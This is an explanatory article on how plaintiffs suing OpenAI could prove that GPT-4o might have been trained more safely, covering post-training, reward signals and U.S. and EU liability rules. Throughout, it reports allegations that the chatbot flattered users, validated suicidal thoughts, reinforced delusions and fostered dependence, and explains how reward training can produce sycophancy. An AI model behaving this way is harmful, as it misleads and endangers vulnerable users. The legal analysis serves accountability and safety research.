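# Proving That a Harmful AI Model Could Have Been Trained More Safely

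## The question and the background needed to follow it

In a design-defect claim over an AI model, an injured person argues that the developer built the model in an unreasonably dangerous way. A large group of these suits in the United States concerns OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The people suing say that long conversations with ChatGPT fed delusions, emotional dependence or suicidal thinking, and they blame OpenAI's design choices. A developer can deny that its chatbot caused the injury. It can also argue that it had no safer way to train the model at the time, or none that would have kept the model useful to everyone else.

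To settle that last argument, a court needs evidence about a training run that nobody carried out. Anyone gathering that evidence has to understand roughly how a developer makes a chatbot, because "training" covers several steps, and a harmful reply may come from any of them or from something other than training.

### How a developer makes an assistant

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

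Training means adjusting the model's parameters. In the first and largest stage, the developer supplies text from websites, books and other sources. At each point in the text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the piece of text that follows, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

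Developers call the later stages of training "post-training". These usually begin with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. People write or select sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. For example, if the samples show an assistant gently questioning a frightened user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him, the model will tend to do the same. Without such samples, its reply to that user depends on what it learned elsewhere.

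The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same message, a scoring system gives each one a number, and the software makes the high-scoring replies more probable. In a common version of the method, this score, called the reward signal, comes from a second model that the developer has trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Suppose a user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful. One reply congratulates him, and the other urges him to ring his doctor. If the people comparing replies tend to pick the warm one, the second model learns to score warmth higher, and after many rounds the assistant congratulates people who should be ringing their doctors. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests, and it can arise without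 anyone at the company wanting it.

Most developers also limit how much the model changes at this stage. Roughly, the software adjusts the model to increase *r* − *βd*, where *r* is the reward, *d* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since the stage began, and *β* is a number the developer chooses. A small *β* lets the model change more to increase the reward, including in ways that exploit flaws in the reward. So a proposal for safer training might change the sample conversations, the instructions to the people comparing replies, or only *β*. The training recipe is the whole combination of data, reward signals, settings and order of stages.

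Developers can add two more layers after training, neither of which changes the model's parameters. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message, such as telling the model to recommend a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. Filters are separate programs that check what the user writes or what the model is about to send, and can block or replace a reply. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas a new round of post-training takes computing time and testing.

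Training here means making the base model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It excludes the system prompt and the filters. A filter may itself be a trained model, but its training is a separate matter. The distinction matters in court because proof that a filter would have caught a dangerous reply may well support a claim that the product as a whole was badly designed, but it does not show whether the developer could have trained the underlying model not to write that reply.

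### What a design defect is

Product liability law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, which is a fault in a single item, from a design defect, which is a fault in the plan for all of them. A ladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect. If every ladder of that type tips over because its base is too narrow, the defect is in the design. A harmful tendency that comes from an AI model's training looks much more like a design defect, since the developer serves the same parameters to many users. Plaintiffs often also claim failure to warn, which concerns what the company told people about the danger.

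Almost any useful product can hurt somebody, so an injury alone does not show that a design was bad. If a ladder tips over and a wider base would have kept it upright for a small extra cost, the maker could have avoided the danger. If every practical ladder tips under the same conditions, the danger looks more like an unavoidable part of using ladders. Lawyers call the wider base a reasonable alternative design, which means a different, practical design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm at acceptable cost. Legal rules differ on whether the injured person has to prove that such a design existed, and on how much weight that proof carries.

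The alternative also matters for causation. If a ladder slid on ice and would have slid even with a wider base, proof that the wider base was cheap does not help the person who was using it. Similarly, in a chatbot case, the alternative training recipe has to change the behaviour that harmed the plaintiff.

### The coordinated cases in California

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew as too flattering, so his parents have to find fault with an earlier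 version.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that, in a November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors going back years before he used it. If a court accepts the first claim, his parents will have fewer alternative training recipes to point to, because one that only produced more helpline referrals might have made little difference to him. Their case would be stronger with a recipe that made the model stop discussing suicide, or keep to its safer answers over months of conversation.

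Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Including the Raines' case, five of the eight suits concern deaths by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other three survived and say that ChatGPT brought on delusions.

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped these eight cases with four newer ones as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination puts separate lawsuits before one judge, who manages the exchange of evidence and the legal motions for all of them. The parties can therefore argue once about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who asked for it expected to question at least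 20 company employees and 15 experts.

The proceeding has grown quickly. At a July hearing before Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees it, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, is also a defendant. In August, Schulman appointed a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). By 1 December, the number of suits had reached 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

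Only some of the faults the plaintiffs allege in GPT-4o come from training. In the memorandum that accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court order, the lawyers for the first group list a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms that convey empathy, heightened sycophancy, encouragement of ever longer conversations, and availability at all hours. Sycophancy and the humanlike manner come largely from post-training, though a system prompt can strengthen or weaken both. Stored memories are usually given to a model as text added to the conversation, and round-the-clock availability is a business decision. The encouragement of longer conversations could come from the reward signal or from the design of the app, and determining which would require the company's records.

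The same memorandum describes all eight original cases as involving one version of the product and harms in or after April 2025. Later cases may not involve that version. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, and the conversations his father's lawyers cite date from that spring, nearly two years after GPT-4o was released. OpenAI changed its models repeatedly in that time. Evidence that a safer training recipe existed for the GPT-4o of early 2025 would therefore not establish that one existed for the model Mathias was using.

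### The federal case and the suits by states

Two of the lawsuits arise from the same event. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, which represents her estate, sued in California state court, where its case is part of the coordinated group. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued separately in federal court in San Francisco. Both estates allege that ChatGPT reinforced and expanded Soelberg's belief that people close to him were conspiring against him.

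On 13 April 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the federal case *Lyons v. OpenAI* or pause it while the state case went ahead. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions and violence towards others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm. He was deciding only where the parties should litigate, but his distinction also matters when looking for a safer training recipe. Training that made a model more careful about suicide might leave it just as ready to agree that a user's mother was plotting against him.

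Michigan Public (2026) reported in April on seven federal suits besides Lyons, filed by families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families say that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. They also say that OpenAI should have alerted the authorities after flagging her account. That second complaint is about the company's conduct, and no change in training would address it.

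On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it set out to build dependence. A state can prove that a statement about safety was false without showing that a safer model was possible, so alternative training matters less to the main charge than to the families' suits. It could still come up if OpenAI defends its statements by arguing that it had done everything anyone then knew how to do.

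### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This matters because strict product liability, which doesn't require an injured person to prove carelessness, applies to products but generally not to services. As of early December 2026, Judge Schulman does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, or to have set a trial date.

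Other courts have not agreed on whether chatbots and online platforms are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over another company's chatbot, a federal judge in 2025 allowed design-defect claims to proceed. According to National Law Review, she treated the chatbot as a product because the plaintiff had targeted specific design features, but a legal commentary on Mondaq says she left the question open. The parties settled before she reached the merits. Even if she did treat the chatbot as a product, a ruling at that early stage does not bind a California court. In California, a state judge held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, and a federal judge the same year declined to label whole platforms and instead considered their functions one at a time. The federal judge's approach would probably help a plaintiff who can identify a particular choice, such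 as a reward signal that favoured agreement, more than one who objects to ChatGPT in general.

If OpenAI wins the argument, the families still have their negligence claims, which depend on whether the company took reasonable care. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 over the design of features that harmed young users. A safer training recipe that OpenAI knew about and could afford would be strong evidence of carelessness in the negligence claims too. AI companies have other defences that could end a case before anyone examines training, including free-speech rights and Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for publishing other people's content.

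### What could count as proof

A more basic objection, suggested by National Law Review, is that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs. The article cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody can say precisely why such a system picks one word over another. No line of code in GPT-4o produced the sentences that Adam Raine read, so an engineer can't point to the part that failed, as they could with a ladder.

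An expert can measure the effect of a training choice without explaining any single sentence the model wrote, much as medical researchers can establish that a drug prevents strokes before they fully understand how. The most direct way is to repeat part of the training with one thing changed, send both versions the same messages, and count the harmful replies. If a competitor's chatbot with similar abilities handled the same conversations better at the same date, that also suggests better behaviour was achievable. Published techniques can show what a careful developer could have read before release. It is harder to infer from a lower rate of harmful replies across thousands of test conversations that one person's conversations would have gone differently.

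## What different liability rules require to be proved

The law governing a family's case determines how much evidence about training the family needs. Under Texas law, the family would have to prove that OpenAI could have built a safer model. Under California law, if a family shows that the design contributed to a death, it can leave OpenAI to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A Florida jury can find a defect without evidence of a safer alternative. These differences may matter even within the coordinated California proceeding. Stein-Erik Soelberg lived in Connecticut and Mathias Habib in Lebanon, so the lawyers may dispute which jurisdiction's rule applies to those cases.

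The burden of proof has two parts. A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence for a jury to consider a point. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the jury is undecided. The burden of persuasion could easily determine the outcome of a case about AI training, because an attempt to retrain a model more safely may give a mixed result.

### Where the injured person must prove an alternative

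The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts can adopt or reject. Under section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff therefore has to prove more than that a safer design was possible. Suppose the recipe OpenAI used led to a dangerous reply in three of every 10,000 conversations about suicide, and an alternative recipe would have cut that to two. A jury might still decide that the original model was reasonably safe.

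Under the official comments on section 2, the alternative design must be practical and technologically feasible, but the plaintiff doesn't have to build a prototype (FindLaw, *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*). A qualified expert's testimony can be enough, even if no manufacturer had adopted the design at the time of sale.

If plaintiffs don't have to build the safer design they propose, a family suing OpenAI is spared the cost of training a second GPT-4o, which only a few companies could do. This may help the family less than it would help someone suing over a ladder, because an engineer can calculate how far a ladder will lean before it tips, but nobody can work out from a training recipe exactly how the finished model will behave. OpenAI could reasonably object to an expert who has not trained even a small model but predicts that different training would have produced a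 safer one. Whether a judge should let the jury hear that expert is a separate question of evidence law.

According to the same FindLaw article, the jury must also consider the alternative's overall safety, not just how it would have performed in the plaintiff's accident. For example, an expert might propose training a model to end any conversation that mentions suicide. That could have protected one user but cut off others who would have taken the model's advice to call a friend. The developer could then argue that the alternative was no safer overall.

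The Restatement has an exception for designs so dangerous and so nearly useless that no sensible person would sell them. One of its examples is an exploding novelty cigar. A plaintiff would struggle to fit a general-purpose chatbot into that exception, since millions of people use such chatbots for harmless work.

Henderson and Twerski, who helped write the requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. They say that it applies in most but not all design cases, and that most American courts already followed it. They also say that consumer expectations are not a workable test on their own. The Restatement therefore treats them as one factor among many, according to FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*. Critics object that the requirement makes an injured person do the manufacturer's engineering. This objection is stronger for AI models than for most products, because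 the developer holds the data, the reward signal and the results of its own tests.

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 82. Products Liability* (1993) requires a person who alleges a design defect to prove that a "safer alternative design" existed and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. The claimant must show that the alternative would, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. The alternative must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the control of the manufacturer or seller.

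The statute's wording ties the alternative closely to the injury in the case, so proof that a different reward signal makes a model less flattering about users' essays would do little to help the case of a family whose relative died by suicide. The statute counts "reasonably achievable" scientific knowledge as well as existing knowledge, so a plaintiff could propose a training method that nobody had yet used if a competent team could have worked it out at the time.

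In Texas, a claimant cannot avoid the requirement by pleading negligence instead of strict liability, because the Legislature defined a products liability action to include negligence, misrepresentation and breach of warranty claims over a defective product. In 2003 it added a presumption that a manufacturer is not liable if the design met mandatory federal safety standards covering the risk, which the claimant can rebut by proving that the standards were inadequate. The presumption would matter for chatbots only if the federal government adopted such standards.

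The Texas rule depends on when a product left the manufacturer's control, so it is hard to apply to a model that never leaves its developer's servers. A ladder leaves the manufacturer's control when it ships to a shop, but OpenAI kept running GPT-4o after releasing it in May 2024 and changed it several times. A court could use the date of the original release, the update in use when the harm happened, or the conversation itself. A later date usually helps the plaintiff, because researchers will have published more safety techniques by then.

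A New Jersey statute gives the developer an absolute defence if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The New Jersey Courts tell jurors in their model instructions that this defence, if proven, "ends the case". If a feasible alternative did exist, the jury still has to consider whether it was reasonable and whether the product was unsafe without it.

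### California's shift of the burden to the developer

California's rule comes from a 1970 accident at a university building site in Santa Cruz. Ray Barker was raising lumber with a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift. When the load seemed to tip, other workers shouted at him to jump. He did, and falling lumber struck him. His expert said the loader needed outriggers, arms that reach out to the ground to steady the machine. The manufacturer's expert replied that no competing loader of similar height had them, though he conceded that one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model. The jury sided with the manufacturer 10 to 2.

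The California Supreme Court reversed the verdict in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* because the trial judge had misdefined "design defect" for the jury. Writing for the court, Tobriner (1978) set out two alternative tests. A plaintiff can prove either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Most American lawyers call this weighing a risk-utility test, while California lawyers tend to call it a risk-benefit test.

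Tobriner reasoned that the burden should shift because the feasibility and cost of an alternative are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". He also made clear that the burden of persuasion shifts, as well as the burden of production. So if the parties' retraining experiments leave a California jury finding the evidence evenly balanced on whether GPT-4o's benefits outweighed its risks, OpenAI should lose on that point. In Texas, the plaintiff has to prove that a safer design existed, and so should lose if the evidence on that question is evenly balanced.

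The Judicial Council of California made this test a standard jury instruction, CACI No. 1204. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made or supplied the product, that harm came from using it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The jury must then decide for the plaintiff unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing them, jurors consider how severe and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and that safer design's cost and disadvantages. A July 2026 supplement revised other instructions but did not change this one (Judicial Council of California, 2026).

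The family therefore does not have to prove that a safer training recipe existed, though the jury can weigh whether one did. In practice, offering no alternative would be a large risk, because OpenAI's witnesses could say that every known way of making the model safer would have made it much worse, and the jury would hear nothing to contradict them.

The family also has to prove that the design caused the harm, which may be harder with a chatbot than with a machine. In *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987), a motorcycle passenger could point to an exposed rear wheel turning close to the foot pegs. Once the evidence showed that the wheel was a cause of the injury, the burden shifted to Honda "without more". The family could try to define the relevant design as all of GPT-4o, and the conversations might then be enough to show causation. OpenAI will probably argue that the family has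 to connect the death to a particular feature, such as sycophancy.

California's rules on causation can still make a safer alternative relevant. Under the council's jury instruction for negligence cases, a defendant can't escape responsibility just because something else also contributed to the harm. If a court applies the same principle to the design claims, Adam Raine's earlier risk factors would not by themselves defeat his parents' case. But alongside the instruction, the council cites an appeal court ruling that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. If OpenAI argues that Adam would have died whichever chatbot he had used, his parents will need to describe how a safer one would have answered him.

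A developer can count more than practical usefulness as a benefit. In 2010 a California appeal court let jurors weigh the appearance of a BMW, reasoning that people do not buy cars only for transport. OpenAI could similarly argue that many users valued GPT-4o's warmth. The families would answer that the warmth was part of the danger. An alternative training recipe that removed the flattery but kept a friendly tone would considerably weaken OpenAI's argument.

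Tobriner allowed juries to judge a design with hindsight. A company that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable if its product turns out to be too dangerous. But under CACI No. 1204, juries judge whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture. A California jury can therefore consider dangers that became clear only after a model's release, while asking whether a safer training recipe was feasible when the developer trained it.

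### When no alternative is necessary

A plaintiff who uses the consumer-expectations test does not need to show an alternative training recipe. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected when used properly or misused in a foreseeable way. The manufacturer can't defend itself with evidence that the product's benefits outweighed its risks. A California appeal court held in 1995 that state-of-the-art evidence is also irrelevant under this test. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, written for plaintiffs' lawyers, calls the risk-benefit instruction the "tougher path" to a verdict.

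The judge first has to decide whether ordinary people can form a minimum expectation of safety about the product. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a woman blamed the design of her car for ankle injuries after a collision pushed a front wheel into the footwell. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have weighed risks and benefits, because people don't know from ordinary experience how a car's structure should perform in a crash like that. But the Judicial Council of California cites a 2010 appeal decision, in a case about asbestos insulation, that a complex product can still fail in a way that any user would recognise.

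Whether the consumer-expectations test applies to a chatbot could depend on what the chatbot did. Most people, even without understanding reinforcement learning, would expect a homework helper not to encourage a teenager to kill himself. But they may have no settled idea of how reliably a chatbot should notice a delusion that develops over three months. The families therefore have good reason to focus their claims on the most shocking replies. If the judge decides that the test doesn't apply, the families will have to argue about the risks and benefits of the design.

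Florida makes consumer expectations its main test. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), William Aubin blamed his cancer on the company's asbestos in building materials. An appeal court applied the Restatement's alternative-design requirement to his claim, but the Florida Supreme Court rejected that requirement, saying that it put a heavier burden on injured people and conflicted with the reasons for strict liability. Either side in Florida may still bring evidence about alternatives. A developer might use it to show that no better design existed, or a plaintiff to show that the danger was easy to avoid.

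### Letting a clear malfunction count as proof of carelessness

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, has proposed a similar shortcut for negligence claims. The plaintiff in such a claim normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which lawyers call a breach. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if an AI model has clearly malfunctioned, the plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could then infer that the developer was careless, but would not have to. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Under either version, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the harm.

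Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to recognise a malfunction. Courts could look for behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as urging someone to commit suicide, or for behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or other people. He thinks either definition would cover a model that validates a user's obvious delusion that his family wants to murder him, if the user then kills someone. The estates in the Soelberg cases make very similar allegations.

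His main argument is that releasing a model that encourages suicide suggests carelessness, because the developer either missed a serious danger that proper testing would have found or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. He adds that proving breach takes time and money, which also reduces what a plaintiff can expect to receive in a settlement. Plaintiffs may also struggle to find experts, because many of the people who understand these models best used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to new models.

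American law already has something like this rule. Courts apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") to accidents that normally happen only through carelessness. In many states, a plaintiff can also use an obvious malfunction as evidence of a product defect without identifying the faulty part. But the version of *res ipsa loquitur* in the Judicial Council of California's notes might be difficult to use after a suicide, because the accident must not result from the plaintiff's own voluntary action. The presumption of carelessness also disappears once the defendant brings enough evidence that it took care, although jurors may still infer carelessness from the facts. Ramakrishnan's proposal would give courts a clearer rule for AI models.

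He concedes that less information about developers' conduct would become public under the rule. If plaintiffs can win without proving exactly what a developer did wrong, they have less reason to investigate its test results, internal arguments and safety decisions. In other industries, such investigations have exposed dangerous products, damaged companies' reputations and prompted regulators to act.

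Ramakrishnan accepts that drawback for two reasons. It seems unfair to him to make a person with a strong claim spend more money and face more uncertainty in order to educate the public. He also expects many plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because juries tend to award larger damages when they see serious wrongdoing. He points to the early suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', which already allege that the company rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. Those allegations show that plaintiffs want the evidence, but the plaintiffs made them under the current rules, so we can't tell from them how hard plaintiffs would look if they could reach a jury without that evidence.

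The parties would also argue over the word "clear." If ChatGPT both validated Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts, as his parents say, and repeatedly directed him to seek help, as OpenAI says, a court would have to decide whether it had clearly malfunctioned. If the court found that it had, OpenAI would probably defend itself by trying to show that it had trained and tested the model as well as anyone could at the time. OpenAI, rather than the parents, would then introduce the evidence about alternative training recipes.

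A developer might go further and say that nobody knew how to prevent the behaviour. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that negligence law can't cover such cases because the court can't identify a reasonable precaution, and that AI developers should therefore face strict liability. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, the developer's alternative was to delay the model or keep it off the market. A jury might accept that argument for a model that had failed its safety tests, but would probably hesitate over one that had helped millions of people.

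### The European Union's new directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and applies the same test of defect to it as to physical goods. The directive replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The older law still governs earlier products, so European claims over the original GPT-4o will mostly fall outside the new directive. A substantial modification made after that date can count as a new product, so the new directive could cover an older model that its developer has since heavily retrained.

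A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider its design, its foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for and any ability to keep learning after release. They look at what the public may expect, not what the injured person expected. The claimant does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. A safer training method could still help a court decide what people were entitled to expect, although the existence of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective.

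The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Damage includes medically recognised harm to a person's mental health, which matters for someone who survives a period of delusion. Several presumptions lighten the burden of proof. A court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A defendant's refusal to disclose evidence can lead to the same presumption.

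If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. A broader presumption applies in technically difficult cases if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, and shows that what remains unproven is likely. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A family might meet this standard with test conversations in which the model repeatedly encouraged delusions, even if nobody could say which part of the training was responsible.

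The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on what its own staff knew. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

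This defence covers only defects that were impossible to discover, not known defects that were impossible to fix. Suppose a developer knew before release that its model flattered disturbed users, but no known training method would have prevented this. In New Jersey, proof that no feasible alternative existed would end the case. Under the EU directive, the developer would have to persuade the court that the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

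### Whether these rules reach a chatbot

Many of the American rules apply only to products, and the 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows why it is hard to decide whether a chatbot is one. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on the company's app. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, no way to report problems, and characters designed to seem human. Legal commentators have disagreed about what she decided, perhaps because her answer was partial.

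A training recipe does not fit neatly into either category. A plaintiff can describe the reward signal as part of the design, like an age check. A developer can reply that the only reason to change the reward signal is to change what the model says, so the complaint is about expression. Plaintiffs would do better to describe the alternative as a change in how the model responds to a user in danger, not as a list of opinions it should not express.

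The social media verdicts of March 2026 did not settle this question. The California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and also decided a claim that they had failed to warn users about the risks, but it did not decide a strict liability claim for defective design. In a suit brought by New Mexico's attorney general, another jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. Neither jury had to find that a platform was a product or that a reasonable alternative design existed. The California verdict will encourage families suing AI companies to rely on negligence. They would then avoid the argument over whether ChatGPT is a product, but would lose the shift in the burden of proof that *Barker* gives them.

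### Proposals to change the rules

Legislators could settle whether AI systems count as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 but Congress has not passed, would treat them as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Like the Restatement, it would require a claimant alleging a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, unless the system's design was manifestly unreasonable. The claimant would therefore have to address the state of the art as part of their case, since a court is unlikely to call an alternative reasonable if nobody could have built it at the time.

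In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would make the most capable AI models products under state law, even if people use them as an online service. Harmful output would count as the product of the model, whether or not anyone foresaw it. That would remove much of the difficulty in *Garcia*, although a developer could still raise a constitutional free-speech defence.

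The Future of Life Institute's bill would neither add an alternative-design requirement nor remove an existing one. Courts would keep using their state's tests for defects but would also consider new factors, such as the quality of the developer's testing, its safeguards against misuse and people's ability to intervene. If Texas adopted the bill as written, a plaintiff there would presumably still have to prove a safer alternative design. In California, the factors would give jurors more to consider when they weigh risks and benefits.

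Under the bill, courts would apply the factors in light of what was possible at the time of the conduct, but a developer that kept up with the state of the art could still lose if its model fell short of the practices in the bill. For example, if no company tested how its chatbot behaved over months of conversation, a court could still find that reasonable testing required it. It is unclear how far a court could go, because the bill defines several of those practices by what is reasonable, and a developer would argue that it is unreasonable to expect a technique that doesn't exist. The bill would also apply to any harm that occurred after it took effect, including harm from models released earlier.

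### The rules compared

| Rule | Who has the burden | Need for an alternative | Relevant date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Third), section 2(b) | Plaintiff | Yes, in most cases; no prototype necessary | Time of sale |
| Texas, section 82.005 | Plaintiff | Yes; it must be feasible and keep the product useful | When the product left the manufacturer's or seller's control |
| New Jersey's absolute defence | Developer, to prove that no feasible alternative existed | Its absence ends the case | When the product left the manufacturer's control |
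| California, risk-benefit test | Plaintiff on causation, then developer on benefits and risks | No, but the jury weighs feasibility, cost and disadvantages | Feasibility at manufacture; danger judged with hindsight |
| California, consumer-expectations test | Plaintiff | No | State of the art is irrelevant |
| Florida, *Aubin* | Plaintiff | No, though either side may offer one | Consumer expectations, with no separate date for an alternative |
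| Ramakrishnan's proposal | Plaintiff on malfunction and causation; in the stronger version, developer on reasonable care | No | When the developer made its choices about training and release |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Claimant, with presumptions that the developer can rebut | No | When the product reached the market, or later while the developer controls it |
| AI LEAD Act (not law) | Claimant | Yes, unless the design is manifestly unreasonable | Time of sale or distribution |
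| Future of Life Institute model bill (not law) | Depends on existing state law | Depends on existing state law | Time of the conduct in question |

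## Stating the behaviour and the alternative precisely enough to test

If a plaintiff said only that GPT-4o was too agreeable and that OpenAI should have given it more safety training, an expert could not test the claim, even if it were true. The expert would not know which replies count as too agreeable, which conversations to examine, or what to change before training the model again.

Some complaints against OpenAI are nearly this general. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, alleges that OpenAI cut back its safety testing and designed the chatbot to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic. Those are at least four faults, and each might need a different remedy. Zane Shamblin's family, who sued after he died by suicide, are more specific. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists their alternatives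 as refusing or ending conversations about self-harm, responding more strongly to crises, and using safeguards already in use elsewhere. But OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end those conversations by retraining the model, rewriting the system prompt or adding a filter, and an expert would need to know which one the family meant.

Plaintiffs file their complaints before they see the company's records, so some vagueness is normal, but they will need more detail by trial. A commentary on Mondaq about defending these cases predicts that evidence of feasible alternative designs will decide them, not general rhetoric about engagement.

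### The five parts of a testable claim

A testable claim has five parts: the behaviour, the conversations in which an expert counts it, its rate in those conversations, the training choice the plaintiff blames, and the change the plaintiff proposes. With invented numbers, a claim might read: "When users said their relatives were plotting against them, GPT-4o agreed in 12 of every 1,000 replies. OpenAI had trained it to earn a thumbs-up from users. If OpenAI had left out that reward signal and kept the rest of the training the same, the model would have agreed in no more than 5 of every 1,000." An expert could run this comparison and find that the plaintiff is wrong.

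The behaviour has to be narrower than "sycophancy", which covers everything from praising a bad poem to endorsing a delusion. A training recipe that reduces one may not reduce the other. Two people reading the same reply should also usually agree on whether it shows the behaviour. They could probably agree on whether a reply endorses a user's accusation against his mother, but they might disagree about whether it is too warm.

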